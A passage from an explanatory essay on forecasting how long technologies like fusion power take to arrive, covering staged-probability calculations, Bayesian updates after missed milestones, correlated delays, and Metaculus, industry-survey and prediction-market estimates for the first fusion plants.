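| One scarce supplier also has to be ready | 0.6% | 18% |
| First stage still unfinished after four years | Under 0.5% | 14% |

Overlapping two stages by two years shortens every outcome by two years. This raises the 10-year forecast most, because many outcomes fall just after year 10. The calculation assumes that the early start causes no rework. That assumption would have been badly wrong at Olkiluoto, where builders started before they had finished the design.

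Suppose a single firm makes an essential part and has a 40% chance of being able to supply it in volume within 10 years and an 80% chance within 20. The developer must finish its own stages and the supplier must be ready, so the forecaster multiplies the chances that each will happen by a given date. Adding an average supplier delay to the total would be a mistake, because the supplier can delay production only if it is ready after the developer.

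A missed date changes both parts of the forecast. Suppose the prototype had a median of four years and isn't finished after four. That rules out all the faster outcomes, and the median for the remaining work is now about 14 years. If the prototype had just been finished, that median would be a little under 12 years.

The delay also makes eventual success less likely. Say that projects that eventually succeed finish the prototype within four years half the time, and projects that never succeed do so only 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, then gives

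$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.21$$

If the developer had finished the prototype on time, the same rule would have raised the chance from 30% to 52%. Reaching a milestone is therefore the strongest evidence when projects that are going to fail rarely reach it. Raising money or signing a customer is weaker evidence, because many companies that later failed had done both.

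If a delay in one stage tends to come with delays in the others, the missed date is worse news. After four years of work, the median remaining wait is 17 years, up from 15 for the whole path at the start, even though both forecasts were calculated correctly. A forecaster who sees a company repeatedly miss its dates should suspect that the stages share a cause of delay, and lengthen the later stages too.

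An anonymous plasma physicist's forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) show how both adjustments work on real projects. The physicist gave an 80% chance that someone would achieve a fusion gain above 5, either continuously or once a second, by 2035. The odds for individual projects included 70% for Commonwealth Fusion's SPARC by 2030 and, by 2035, 50% each for ITER, Renaissance Fusion and Type One Energy and 30% each for Tokamak Energy and Marvel Fusion.

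If those six projects were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98%. The physicist's estimate of 80% was more sensible, because several of the projects use similar magnets and could run into the same problems in the plasma.

The physicist also gave SPARC a 30% chance of success by 2025, but it didn't succeed by then. Ruling out that 30% leaves 70 percentage points, of which 40 are for success in 2026–2030, so the 70% forecast falls to 57% (40/70). It should fall further, because Commonwealth Fusion now expects SPARC's first plasma only in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). ITER's chance has dropped from 50% to close to zero, since it doesn't plan to use deuterium–tritium fuel until 2039. The 80% forecast for the whole field should also fall.

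### Current forecasts of fusion power

Metaculus has run a question on the first 100-megawatt fusion power plant since 2016. It combines the forecasts of about 250 people.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | August 2033 | October 2040 | June 2053 |
| June 2025 | May 2034 | November 2041 | August 2055 |

The median date in Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* (2016) slipped by 13 months over about six months, so the expected wait grew. The June 2025 median was 16 years away, the same as in the worked example, but the forecasters were far less certain. The middle half of their range runs from 9 to 30 years, compared with about 13 to 20 in the example with independent stages. They seem right to be less certain, since they had no finished fusion plants to learn from and the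 example's three stages leave out a lot that could go wrong.

The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast closely fit a lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 0.9. That curve gives about a 29% chance of a fusion plant within 10 years and 59% within 20. These chances are much higher than the example's 1.5% and 23%, mainly because the Metaculus question covers every developer in the world, while the example covers one that will probably fail.

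Plant size also matters. Helion's Orion, planned at 50 megawatts, would be too small to count, but Commonwealth Fusion's first power plant, ARC, would count at its planned 400 megawatts. The company's target for ARC is the early 2030s, which is before the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance of such a plant.

Fusion companies are more optimistic than these forecasters, though less so than in 2025. That year, 84% of companies in the industry association's survey expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s, and 53% expected it by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The first figure fell to 71% in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, although the later wording, "by the 2030s", is less clear. These figures are shares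 of companies, not probabilities. The share fell even though private investment rose by 70% that year, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, are harder to interpret. According to Solflare's *When will nuclear fusion be achieved?*, prices on the Kalshi market in June 2026 implied a 32% chance that someone would "achieve" nuclear fusion before 2030, 49% before 2035 and 53% before 2040. The market's rule does not define "achieved", and it lists the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences among the organisations that will verify the outcome.

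Those prices also imply that fusion, if not yet achieved, has about a 10% chance of being achieved each year until 2030, 6% a year in the early 2030s and under 2% a year after that. There is no obvious engineering reason for the chance to drop so much just as the first pilot plants are due. Part of the explanation for the drop may be that few people trade on distant dates, because their money could be tied up for years. Octagon AI, a site that publishes automated analyses of such markets, counted only 2,871 contracts traded and found that the main dispute was over what "achieved" means.

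Small markets can also contradict each other. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Helion Energy deliver 50 MW of fusion-generated electricity to Microsoft* put the chance of delivery before 2029 at 18%. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, apparently only four of them, gave the same delivery a 15% chance before 2030. A later deadline can't make delivery less likely, so at least one group was wrong or the news had changed between the two dates. The Manifold figure should now be close to zero, because Siebens has said that Orion will not reach 50 megawatts in 2028.

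Forecasters expect a long gap between the first fusion plant and wide use. In 2025 the Metaculus median for a private fusion company's first yearly profit was October 2046, about five years after the forecast date for the first 100-megawatt plant. Metaculus' *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* (2022) had an estimate of 2075, 34 years after that first plant. That is a slower rise than for most of the technologies Gross and colleagues studied, but the target is much larger.

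The forecasters think very capable AI would change this only a little. In January 2025, 35 of them answering Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) gave a 12% chance that fusion would pass 10% of the world's energy within five years of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

Forecasters can also underestimate how fast progress will come, particularly in software. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. In September 2026, less than a year after the forecast, OpenAI published a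 solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month. Unlike mass production, this did not require building a factory.
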